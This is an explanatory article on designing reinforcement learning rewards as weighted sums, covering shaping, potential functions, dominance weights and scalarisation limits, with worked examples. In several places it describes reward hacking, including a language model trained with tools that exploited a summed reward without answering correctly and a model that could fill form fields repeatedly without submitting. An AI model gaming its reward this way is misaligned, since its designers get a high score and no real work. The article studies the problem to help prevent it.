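# Reward Shaping with Weighted Sums of Reward Terms, and the Risk of Reward Hacking

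## How a reward is built from weighted terms

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and changes so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. For robots, vehicles and, more recently, language models, designers often define the reward as a weighted sum. They choose a few easily understood quantities, such as speed, safety and energy use, multiply each by a weight, and add the results. The program often learns what its designer intended, but sometimes it learns to get a high total without completing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

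### Agents, episodes and returns

The program in training is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step the agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, today usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, which may be success, a failure such as a fall, or a cap on the number of steps. Training maximises the return, meaning the rewards of an episode added up, with later ones usually counting for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, define it in the standard way:

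G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. At γ = 0.99, a common choice for simulated robots, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts less than 1% as much.

A language model fits the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the episode is the whole response. Responses end, so the return stays finite without discounting. Nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1.

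The most faithful reward is often the simplest, 1 for success and 0 for everything else, but such a sparse reward is hard to learn from. Training strengthens behaviour that the agent has already tried, and an untrained agent tries things more or less at random. If every attempt fails, they all return 0, and the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Long tasks make this much worse. If success takes 20 correct choices in a row and the agent gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million episodes. Yang and colleagues describe the same exponential decline for language models that work through long chains of reasoning and are rewarded only for the final answer. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) lists sparse reward first among the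 pitfalls in reward design. The usual remedy is to reward the agent for progress along the way.

### The weighted sum

Once a designer pays for several things at once, they have to become one number. The common recipe is

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each rᵢ is a reward term, one readable component such as forward speed, and each wᵢ is its weight. A negative weight turns a term into a penalty. Some robot-training software has this form built in. On mjlab's *Rewards* page, the designer registers each term by name with a weight, and the software adds them up at every step; the sample settings give staying alive a weight of 1.0 and joint torque a weight of −0.0001. *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for robots in space, uses weighted sums throughout. Its positive terms follow the order of the job (approach the target, turn the gripper the right way, make contact) and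 its penalties cover safety and efficiency. The developers' reason is the one given above: a continuous signal lets the agent learn from far fewer attempts.

Designers also like the form because each term has a name and a meaning, which makes the reward easy to read. They can log the terms separately during training and see, for example, that the total is rising while the speed term stays flat. They can also change one weight and retrain without rewriting anything. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) argue that the linear form is less crude than it looks, because a term can contain any curve or threshold the designer needs. They also note that only the direction of the weight vector matters. Doubling every weight doubles every return but doesn't change the ranking of behaviours, so the designer is really choosing a set of ratios. These ratios set the exchange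 rates between terms, meaning how much of one the agent can give up for a unit of another without losing return.

### A worked example: the Hopper

The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. It has a torso, thigh, leg and foot, with three powered joints between them, and researchers have used it as a test task for over a decade. Gymnasium's *Hopper* page, the documentation in a widely used library of such tasks, gives the reward at each step as

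r = 1 × (forward speed) + 1 × (upright bonus) − 0.001 × (control cost)

The upright bonus is 1 per step until the robot falls, which ends the episode early. The control cost is the sum of the squared actions at the three joints. Each action lies between −1 and 1, so the weighted penalty is at most 0.003 per step, or 3 over a full episode of 1,000 steps, which is small enough to ignore in the calculations.

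We can compare three policies: one that stands still, one that runs at speed 2 and falls after 200 steps, and one that hops at speed 2 for the whole episode.

| Policy | Distance covered | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | 0 m | 1,000 | about 100 |
| Runs at speed 2, falls after 200 steps | 3.2 m | 600 | about 260 |
| Hops at speed 2 for 1,000 steps | 16 m | 3,000 | about 300 |

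Without discounting, the robot that never moves beats the one that runs and falls by 400 points, because the upright bonus from 800 extra steps is worth more than all the running. At γ = 0.99 the order flips, even with the same terms and weights, because discounting shrinks the upright bonus from distant steps to almost nothing. The ranking of two behaviours can therefore depend on the discount factor, which is not part of the weighted sum. The robot that hops to the end comes first in both columns, so the reward ranks the best of these behaviours correctly but can misrank the worse ones an agent tries while learning.

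In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained the Hopper and similar robots by making random changes to a policy and moving towards those that scored better. With the upright bonus in place, this method found policies that made the robot stand still for a thousand steps. They took these to be local optima, policies that no small change improves even though a better one exists further away, and subtracted the bonus during training.

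Removing the bonus can also hurt training. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with the bonus set to 0, 1 and 5, using ten runs for each, and then scored every policy without the bonus. With no bonus, the walker struggled to find a basic gait and tended to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step. The default of 1 did best by a wide margin. They trained at γ = 0.99, so discounting alone does not prevent standing still if the bonus is large enough.

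### Objective terms, shaping rewards and proxies

The speed term directly expresses the Hopper task's stated goal, which is to hop forward. Staying upright is not itself the goal, and Reda and colleagues treat the upright bonus as a shaping reward, which guides learning but does not define success. The control cost could be part of the objective or a shaping reward. For an owner who pays for the battery, low effort is part of the goal. In the benchmark, the control cost mostly keeps the movements small, and *Can we hop in general?* (2024) describes it as a regularisation cost. The formula adds objective terms and shaping rewards in the same way, so the agent can collect return from either.

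Shi and Knox distrust shaping rewards for that reason. They think such rewards build in the designer's ideas about how to do a task, when the reward should concern the outcome. Yang and colleagues argue that, in language models, every shaping term gives the policy something else to exploit, so sparse rewards are harder to hack. The walker that could not find its gait is an example in favor of shaping. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, but the upright bonus and most other hand-written terms do not have that form.

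Even a term meant to state the objective usually measures only something close to it. Shi and Knox describe a designer of a driving agent who starts with wishes such as "avoid traffic" and asks why each one matters until only fundamental objectives remain, in this case a shorter trip. The designer then needs a quantity that a computer can record for each objective. Trip time is easy to record. For avoiding collisions, they suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), since a crash produces a spike in both. But an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian also produces a spike, while a slow scrape along a parked car produces hardly any. Acceleration is a proxy here, meaning a measurable reward that stands in for what the designer wants (the true objective).

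Shi and Knox propose making proxies harder to game by using several for each objective, chosen so that an agent could game all of them at once only by coming close to achieving the objective itself. This seems to contradict the warning that each added term gives the agent another way to exploit the reward. Distinguishing terms that measure the same objective again from terms that reward something else resolves part of the conflict. The rest remains because an agent maximizing a plain sum does not need to satisfy all the proxies at once, and gaming the easiest one may be enough.

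Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy is hackable with respect to a true reward if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers what the designer cares about. If the true objective is distance, the undiscounted Hopper reward meets this definition, because switching from the run that ends in a fall to standing still raises the return from 600 to 1,000 and cuts the distance from 3.2 metres to zero. The definition is deliberately strict, in that the existence of such a pair of policies is enough, even if training never finds it. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead define reward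 hacking as occurring when optimisation systematically moves a model towards outputs that score high on the proxy and do worse on the true objective. This is the everyday sense of the term, and it includes what other researchers call specification gaming.

### Terms written by language models

Until recently, people wrote nearly all reward terms by hand. For control tasks, a designer can now describe the robot and the task in ordinary language, and a language model returns reward code, a short program that computes the terms and adds them up. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a prompt that describes the Hopper robot in a few sentences and gives the aim as hopping as far forward as possible while keeping balance. The two parts of that aim correspond closely to the speed term and the upright bonus. By contrast, *SUN* (2026), a system for training robots, keeps a fixed set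 of terms drawn from earlier work in control engineering and has the language model adjust only the weights.

In language model training, the terms often come from a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for scoring a response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as the sum over all criteria of w × s(c, x, y), where s is the score on criterion c and w is its weight. Robot designers use the same formula, but with terms computed from sensor readings instead of text. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for a warning about side effects and 1 for plain language. A language model acting as a judge commonly decides whether the response meets each criterion. Supporters like rubrics for much the same reasons that robot designers like named terms. A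 person can see why a response got its score and can change what is rewarded. But a language model may also write the criteria, and Yang and colleagues note that judges have biases, including a preference for long answers. Because the scores are added together, a response can also make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. In the medical example, a response with the wrong dose can still get 4 points out of 9.

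### Weights, terms or the sum

An agent may game a weighted sum because the designer chose the right terms but the wrong weights. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. Cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the reward gives 1 for each. The robot therefore prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 to the owner, to cleaning only the kitchen, worth 3. Correct weights would remove the problem. In the undiscounted Hopper, any weight above 2 on forward speed makes the run that ends in a fall score higher than standing still.

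The terms may also be at fault, because one is missing or measures the wrong thing. If the cleaning robot's reward covers only the attic, no weight on the attic will get the kitchen cleaned. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a language model to use tools, describes a case of doubtful measurement. The reward added terms for correctness and for grounding the answer in evidence, then subtracted penalties for cost, redundancy and number of actions. The training software gave the reward function only the model's text and the reference answer, so the developers had to extract grounding, cost and redundancy from the transcript the model itself had written.

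The same reward illustrates the remaining possibility, that the fault lies in adding the terms. Each term counted toward the total whether or not the answer was correct. The developers found that the sum produced better behaviour than correctness alone, but also that it "describes a good agent without requiring one", and the model later exploited this. A different aggregation rule, such as counting the other terms only when the answer is correct, would prevent this exploit without changing the terms or weights. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of rule as a separate problem and replaces the sum of rubric points with a statistical estimate of the response's quality.

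The three explanations are hard to tell apart from a single failure, because a missing term is equivalent to a term with weight zero, and a large enough penalty works almost like a hard requirement. If an agent games its reward, something in the formula is wrong, but finding out which part requires an experiment that changes one part and holds the other two fixed.

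## When adding a reward term changes the best behaviour

Designers add shaping rewards to help an agent learn the same task faster. Whether the task stays the same depends on the form of the added term. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a family of terms that a designer can add to any reward without changing which policies are best. Outside that family, even a tiny bonus can give the agent more total reward for never finishing the task than for finishing it.

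### A small bonus for every step

Suppose a robot is standing next to its goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward R and ends the episode. To keep the robot going, the designer also gives a bonus b for every step on which the episode continues. The robot can finish now, for a return of R, or wait one step and then finish, for b + γR. Waiting is better when

b + γR > R, or equivalently b/(1 − γ) > R

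A robot that waits forever collects the bonus b at every step, for a total discounted value of b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ). If waiting one step is better than finishing, waiting another step is too, because the robot's situation hasn't changed. The best policy is then never to finish. The distance to the goal doesn't affect this condition, because the robot also collects the bonus on the way there.

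At γ = 0.99, a bonus collected at every step indefinitely adds up to 100 times its size. For a goal with R = 1, any bonus above 0.01 is therefore too large, and a bonus of 0.02 makes lingering worth 2, twice the value of the goal. A grid-world agent exploited a step bonus of 0.02 in one of the later experiments with model-written reward code. A time limit doesn't help much, because at this bonus 69 steps of waiting are already worth more than finishing at once. Without discounting, any positive bonus makes it worth delaying the finish for as long as the time limit allows.

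A penalty for every step has the opposite effect. It gives the agent a reason to end the episode as soon as possible, which may mean failing. If the penalty is 0.02 per step and the goal is 200 steps away, walking there returns about −1.6, while falling over immediately returns 0. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives the general rule that adding a constant to every reward is harmless if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length. Tasks that end in success or failure usually don't meet that condition.

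### Rewarding changes in potential

Ng and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from a potential function Φ (phi), which assigns a number to every state. For a robot looking for a goal, the potential might be minus the distance to it. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Apart from a small effect of discounting, moving to a higher potential earns reward and moving back costs the same amount. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

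[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. Only the two ends remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the first part to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Either way, the total depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

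This is also why an agent can't increase its total shaping reward by going in a loop. A loop of L steps that starts and ends in state s adds γ^L Φ(s) − Φ(s), which is a small gain when the potential is negative. But the loop also delays all later shaping rewards, which changes their discounted total from −Φ(s) to −γ^L Φ(s). The sum is −Φ(s), the same as without the loop.

The cancellation works only if the agent loses reward for moving back. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a 9-by-9 grid, through a gap in a wall or in a line of lava, to a goal worth at most 1. One version of the reward counted every gain in potential but ignored every loss, so stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares earned up to 0.118 per round trip, or about 2 in total if repeated forever. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned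 the task, and nearly all their test episodes contained loops. When the same distances were used in the proper potential form, only 3 of 20 runs failed to learn. A simulated bicycle in the 1990s rode in circles for the same reason: it lost no reward for moving back.

We can now give the lingering robot its bonus in a harmless form. Let Φ be −2 in every state before the goal and 0 at the goal. A step that doesn't reach the goal gives γ(−2) + 2 = 0.02, the same as the old bonus. The step that reaches the goal gives 0 + 2 = 2, in addition to the goal reward of 1.

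| Policy | Return from the goal reward alone | Return with a bonus of 0.02 per step | Return with the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes now | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Waits 100 steps, then finishes | 0.37 | 1.63 | 2.37 |
| Never finishes | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The plain bonus reverses the order. The potential adds 2 to every row, so finishing now is still best by the same margin. This potential is constant, so it doesn't guide the robot. A useful one rises towards the goal, and the cancellation works the same way.

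### In what sense the form is necessary

Adding a reward term of the potential form keeps the best policies the same in every environment and with every original reward, even if the potential is badly chosen. According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, any other added term may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows something more about the task. Each such term leads to a worse policy in some task, but not necessarily in the one at hand.

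A bonus of 0.005 per step is not potential-based, but it makes lingering worth only 0.5, so the robot still finishes when the goal is worth R = 1. If the goal is worth 0.4, the same bonus makes the robot linger. A designer who knows how much lingering and reaching the goal are worth can use the bonus safely.

Recent work offers guarantees for other forms of shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews several, most of them meant for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states and are hard to write as a potential. One method from 2025, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping, uses the agent's estimates of future reward to correct the bonus at each step, so that actions that are worse for the task stay worse overall. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, it kept the benefit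 of curiosity, while earlier corrections did no better than unshaped exploration. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies. Another 2025 approach defines the potential over the agent's whole history, including what it has learned. If that potential is bounded and only rises during training, the policy eventually gets arbitrarily close to optimal, whereas the original theorem guarantees exact optimality.

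### Potentials as starting guesses

Many learning algorithms keep Q-values, which are estimates of the return the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, compared two such learners. The first receives shaping rewards from a potential Φ. The second receives none, but its Q-values start higher by Φ(s) in each state s. After each step, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

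r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where r is the task reward and the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. The second learner has no shaping rewards in its error, but its stored values already contain Φ(s′) and Φ(s), so the error comes out the same. Given the same experience, the two make identical corrections forever. Their Q-values differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses by comparing actions treats both learners alike.

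A fixed potential is therefore equivalent to a first guess about how good each state is. Experience can correct a bad guess, which is consistent with the best policy staying the same, but the correction may take a very long time. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, an agent may need exponentially many steps to find the goal even once. The equivalence is exact for learners that store a value for each state-action pair in a table. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

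The potential may also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the sum still telescopes if each state's potential is the one in force when the agent visited it:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

One experiment used a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. One group of agents received a new random potential between 0 and 50 at every step. Another received a random potential between 0 and the current distance to the goal, which on average rewarded moving away from it. Both groups learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping. No choice of starting values can reproduce shaping with a changing potential, because the later changes are unknown when training starts.

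The result matters now that designers can get potentials from other models. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) derives a potential from a model that interprets images, and relies on the result to keep improving that potential while the agent trains. The result can fail for algorithms that reuse stored experience, however. Bahrpeyma notes that the terms no longer cancel if the software updates the potential of the state the agent reached but keeps the old value for the state it left.

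### Where episodes end

The telescoping sum leaves γ^T Φ(s_T) at the end of an episode, and the agent can influence which state s_T is. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with potential zero, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the zero-reward exit whenever γ is above about 0.1, which is true of practically every setting in use. Counting the potential as zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, fixes this. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

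The remedy has a side effect when the potentials are negative, as they are with minus the distance to the goal. Any step that ends the episode then raises the potential to zero, even if it ends in failure. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, with straight-line distance as the potential, an agent halfway to the goal received about +0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most +0.12 for a step towards the goal. The shaping total over the whole episode is the same for both endings, so dying is never the best policy, but an untrained agent has yet to learn that. In the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. A positive potential would remove the reward for dying but would also penalise the step into the goal. With a real robot, each early failure can break something, and the guarantee about the final policy doesn't prevent those failures.

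### The best policy and the one that training finds

The theorem is about which policy is best, but training may never find that policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which proposes taking potentials from a language model, acknowledges that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount. Its pilot experiment ran without shaping, so it doesn't show whether the model's potentials help.

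Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this more directly. They fixed the tasks, the learning algorithm and the analysis in advance, changed only the reward, and trained ten agents per condition. The agents saw only a small area around themselves. In the lava task with the larger view, a potential based on the shortest safe path raised the average success rate over training to 0.84, from 0.56 without shaping. That difference was only just statistically significant, but it was clearer with the smaller view. A potential based on straight-line distance pointed through the lava and gave no detectable benefit. Both potentials carry the same guarantee, but only the shortest-path potential told the agents where the gap was, which they couldn't see for themselves.

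The shortest-path potential also hurt learning in one condition, the task with a wall and the smaller view. There, 3 of 10 agents trained with it got stuck in loops and never learned, while all 10 unshaped agents did. The negative potential gave these agents a small reward on every step, like the 0.02 in the table, and in the failed runs an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. The cause of the failures is still unknown. The per-step reward seemed to explain them, but 2 of 10 agents still never learned when the experimenters shifted the potential so that this reward became a penalty.

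### A wrong objective stays wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, even when that ranking is bad. For example, the undiscounted Hopper reward ranks standing still above running and falling, and no potential will reverse that order. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, this kind of shaping therefore cannot change whether a proxy is hackable.

For the same reason, a potential cannot express a new preference. Suppose a designer gives the Hopper its upright bonus of 1 per step as a potential-based term, with γ = 0.99. The potential has to be −100 while the robot is upright and 0 once the episode ends, so falling earns 100 points, and the robot has no more incentive to stay upright than before. If the designer cares about falls, smooth movement or battery use for their own sake, the terms for them are meant to change the best policy, so they belong in the objective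 with weights that reflect how much they matter.

### Why designers often use other terms

A simple bonus is easier to write than a potential, but it doesn't guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes most practical shaping as bonuses for subgoals, such as +0.2 for picking up a key, and the reward code that language models wrote in the study had no such guarantee either. A one-time bonus can't accumulate as a per-step bonus can, but it can still send the agent on a detour to fetch a key it doesn't need. A potential needs a sensible value for every state, which for the shortest-path version required a map of the whole grid. The discount factor in the shaping term must also match the one used in training, and the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, conditions that *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026)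 repeats for language model agents. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee faster learning. *HarnessMDP* (2026), on training a controller for the software around a language model, proves a version of the theorem but sets every potential to zero in its experiments, leaving only the final reward.

Guaranteed shaping can have no effect in language model training. Many training methods compare whole attempts at the same prompt by their total reward, and with no discounting and a final potential of zero, guaranteed shaping adds the same constant to every attempt. *Tev* (2026), which builds long tasks for language model agents, deliberately gives up the guarantee so that partial progress counts. It rewards changes in a progress measure that reaches 1 only when an automatic checker accepts the work, and it doesn't reset the measure to zero at the end. A failed attempt that got most of the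 way therefore scores higher than one that made no progress, while losing and regaining progress still earns nothing.

Any successful attempt in *Tev* scores higher than any failed one, but a policy that never succeeds can still have a higher average than one that sometimes does. A policy that always stopped at 0.9 would average 0.9, while one that succeeded half the time and otherwise made no progress would average 0.5. *What Broke & Why* recommends a stricter rule, which is to give points for intermediate steps only when the model reaches the real goal. If filling in a field on a web form earns points by itself, a model can learn to fill in fields over and over without ever submitting the form. The stricter rule prevents this, but it also means that a model that never reaches the goal gets no signal from its failures, and the extra points were added to provide that signal.

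## What weights can and cannot fix: the theory of weighted sums

A designer can give success a much larger weight than the extra points in the sum, instead of withholding those points until the agent succeeds. This works well if every outcome is certain, but less well when the agent maximises an average. Some behaviours never score highest, whatever the weights.

### Weights as exchange rates

The ratio of two weights sets a fixed exchange rate between their terms. If a delivery robot gets 2 points per metre and loses 0.5 points per unit of energy, it gains reward whenever an extra metre takes less than 4 units of energy, whether its battery is full or nearly empty. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a case where a fixed rate is exactly right: a mining company multiplies the kilos of each mineral by the day's price and adds the results to get the total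 value of what it has mined.

In a weighted sum, the weights set how much gain on one term offsets a loss on another. An agent can therefore make up for failure on an important term by scoring well on easier ones, as the medical response with the wrong dose did. This is called compensation, and it isn't always a fault, since a designer who combines speed and energy use wants the agent to trade one for the other. It becomes a fault when the designer intends a term as a requirement but the formula lets other terms make up for it. Such trade-offs are easy to overlook, and some audits of published rewards look for them by calculating the point at which two outcomes score the same.

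Even if the weights express the right trade-off between terms, the designer can't tell from them how much of each term the agent will deliver. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) gives the example of an engineer who wants to double a power system's average output. Doubling the weight on output may not achieve this, because the environment determines which combinations of output and other terms are possible. If the next more productive policy still loses too much on the other terms at the new weight, the agent's behaviour doesn't change. A slightly larger weight may then change it completely.

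### Making success outweigh everything else

Suppose success is worth W points and the easier terms, such as smooth movement, can together add between 0 and E points per episode. If W is larger than E, every successful episode scores higher than every failed one, because a success gets at least W and a failure at most E. We call this the dominance argument.

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), language models that search for information receive a score between 0 and 1 for the final answer, plus a bonus of at most 0.25 for progress in finding the relevant material. A fully correct answer therefore always receives a higher total reward than a completely wrong one. However, a partly correct answer can receive less than a worse one. For example, an answer that scores 0.5 without a bonus totals 0.5, while one that scores 0.3 with the full bonus totals 0.55.

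With several priorities, each weight has to exceed the sum of all the weights below it, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) builds a reward for self-driving cars this way. Satisfying a rule adds more reward than satisfying all the less important rules combined, and the average margin by which the car satisfies its rules breaks ties. If the weights double at each level, the top rule of ten has 512 times the weight of the lowest.

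This works for rules that a car either keeps or breaks. If violations are a matter of degree, a large gain elsewhere may still outweigh a tiny violation of an important rule. To stop the car from accepting a violation of 0.001 units to gain one unit of a lesser term, the weight ratio must exceed 1,000, and a smaller violation needs a larger ratio. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) proves that a weighted sum of violations ranks any two decisions in the intended order once the ratios are large enough, but the ratios needed depend on the two decisions.

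The limits must also hold for the whole discounted episode. At γ = 0.99, a smoothness bonus of up to 0.03 per step can total up to 3 points, while a success worth 10 points is discounted to about 1.3 if it comes after 200 steps. A rough but successful episode can then score lower than a smooth one that never finishes.

### Why the guarantee fails under risk

Few policies succeed every time, and training maximises the expected return, which is the average over many episodes. With a success weight of 10, lowering the success probability by 10 percentage points lowers the expected return by only 1 point. If the agent gains an average of 1.5 points from easier reward terms in exchange, its expected return still rises.

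| Policy | Success rate | Average points for success | Average easy points | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Smooth | 85% | 8.5 | 2.0 | 10.5 |

If the easy terms never exceed 3 points, every success in this example still scores higher than every failure. But this dominance argument applies only to single episodes. Training compares policies by their average return, and the smooth policy has a higher average than the careful one even though it fails three times as often.

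A larger success weight W does limit the loss of success, because a policy that maximises the expected return can fall short of the best achievable success rate by at most E/W. With 3 points of easy terms, this limit is 30 percentage points at a weight of 10, 3 percentage points at 100, and 0.3 at 1,000. But large weights make the easy terms hard to learn. At a weight of 1,000 and a success rate of 90%, random variation in success alone gives the return a standard deviation of 300 points, which obscures the effect of anything the agent does to earn the 3 points from the easy terms.

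Some designers want a lexicographic order, a strict ranking in which a less important term matters only when policies tie on the more important ones. In a small environment with finitely many deterministic policies (policies that make no random choices), a large enough weight on the more important term reproduces this order, but the designer would have to know the smallest gap between the policies' success rates. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that there is generally no straightforward way to write such priorities as a single reward without sometimes encouraging the agent to put a lesser objective first. Its algorithms take several rewards in order, maximise the most important, and use the next only to choose among the policies that remain. Designers can also use constraints, such as a cap on the collision rate, although *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective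 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such method as a weighted sum whose weights adjust automatically during training.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives strict priorities from a version of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. The standard version assumes that a large enough chance of a better outcome can always make up for a small enough chance of a worse one. Strict priorities break that assumption, so the paper replaces the single number with an ordered list of numbers. Designers may not often want this. A car that put safety strictly before travel would stay parked, because driving always adds some risk of a crash. For most tasks, the designer has to choose a finite exchange rate between success and everything else.

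### Behaviours that no weights select

Suppose an agent has three policies to choose from, and they score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two terms. Switching from any of them to another lowers the score on at least one term, so all three are Pareto-optimal. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum for (4, 4) is 4, while the better of the other two policies gets at least 5.

| Weights | Score of (10, 0) | Score of (0, 10) | Score of (4, 4) |
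|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

A compromise at (6, 6) would win for any first weight between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph with one term on each axis, the straight line between the extremes passes through (5, 5), so (6, 6) lies above it and (4, 4) below. Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler towards the points from the upper right, at an angle set by the weights, until it touches one. The ruler never touches a point that lies below the line between two others, as (4, 4) does. In this field, the convex hull is the set of policies that are best for some choice of weights, so it excludes the policy at (4, 4).

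A designer may well want a policy from the dent. In the mining example, the company might prefer a site with smaller amounts of two minerals to a site rich in only one, because its clients have different needs. Or suppose the terms are speed and safety, and the policies are a reckless car, a parked car and a careful driver at (4, 4). As the designer raises the weight on safety, the agent switches from reckless to parked without ever choosing the careful driver. Someone tuning by hand could easily assume that a weight in between would produce the careful driver. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports a related problem in its experiments, where many different weightings led to solutions already found.

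Other ways of combining the terms can select the compromise. Scoring each policy by the smaller of its two totals gives 4 to the compromise and 0 to the extremes. Another method, Chebyshev scalarisation, scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. In the same experiments, it found solutions in dents that weighted sums missed, but the weighted sum did better in one of the two.

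These rules also make learning harder, because the value of an action comes to depend on what the agent has already earned. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives an example in which the agent tries to maximize the smaller of its two totals. It can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5) to them. If it already has (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and end with (7, 7). If it has (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), because the smaller total is higher in (5, 5) than in (9, 4). Standard algorithms assume that the best action depends only on the current state, so the designer has to add the running totals to what the agent observes.

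Sometimes the designer can put the curve inside a term and keep the sum. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a car hitting something. The risk of injury rises faster than the force of impact, so many light bumps are less dangerous than one heavy crash with the same total force. A term that converts the force at each step into a risk of injury can capture this. But a term computed at each step can't capture a harm that depends on the total over a month, such as exposure to a toxic substance.

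### What randomising recovers

An agent that flips a coin before each episode to choose between the policies at (10, 0) and (0, 10) averages (5, 5). This beats the compromise policy at (4, 4) on both terms, so there is no reason to choose the compromise if only averages matter. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows more generally that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal combination of averages once policies may randomise.

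The weights still can't make an agent that maximises the sum prefer the balanced mixture. With equal weights, the coin flip, both extremes and every other mixture of the two score 5. With any other weights, one extreme scores highest. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses among such mixtures using a non-linear measure that favours balance.

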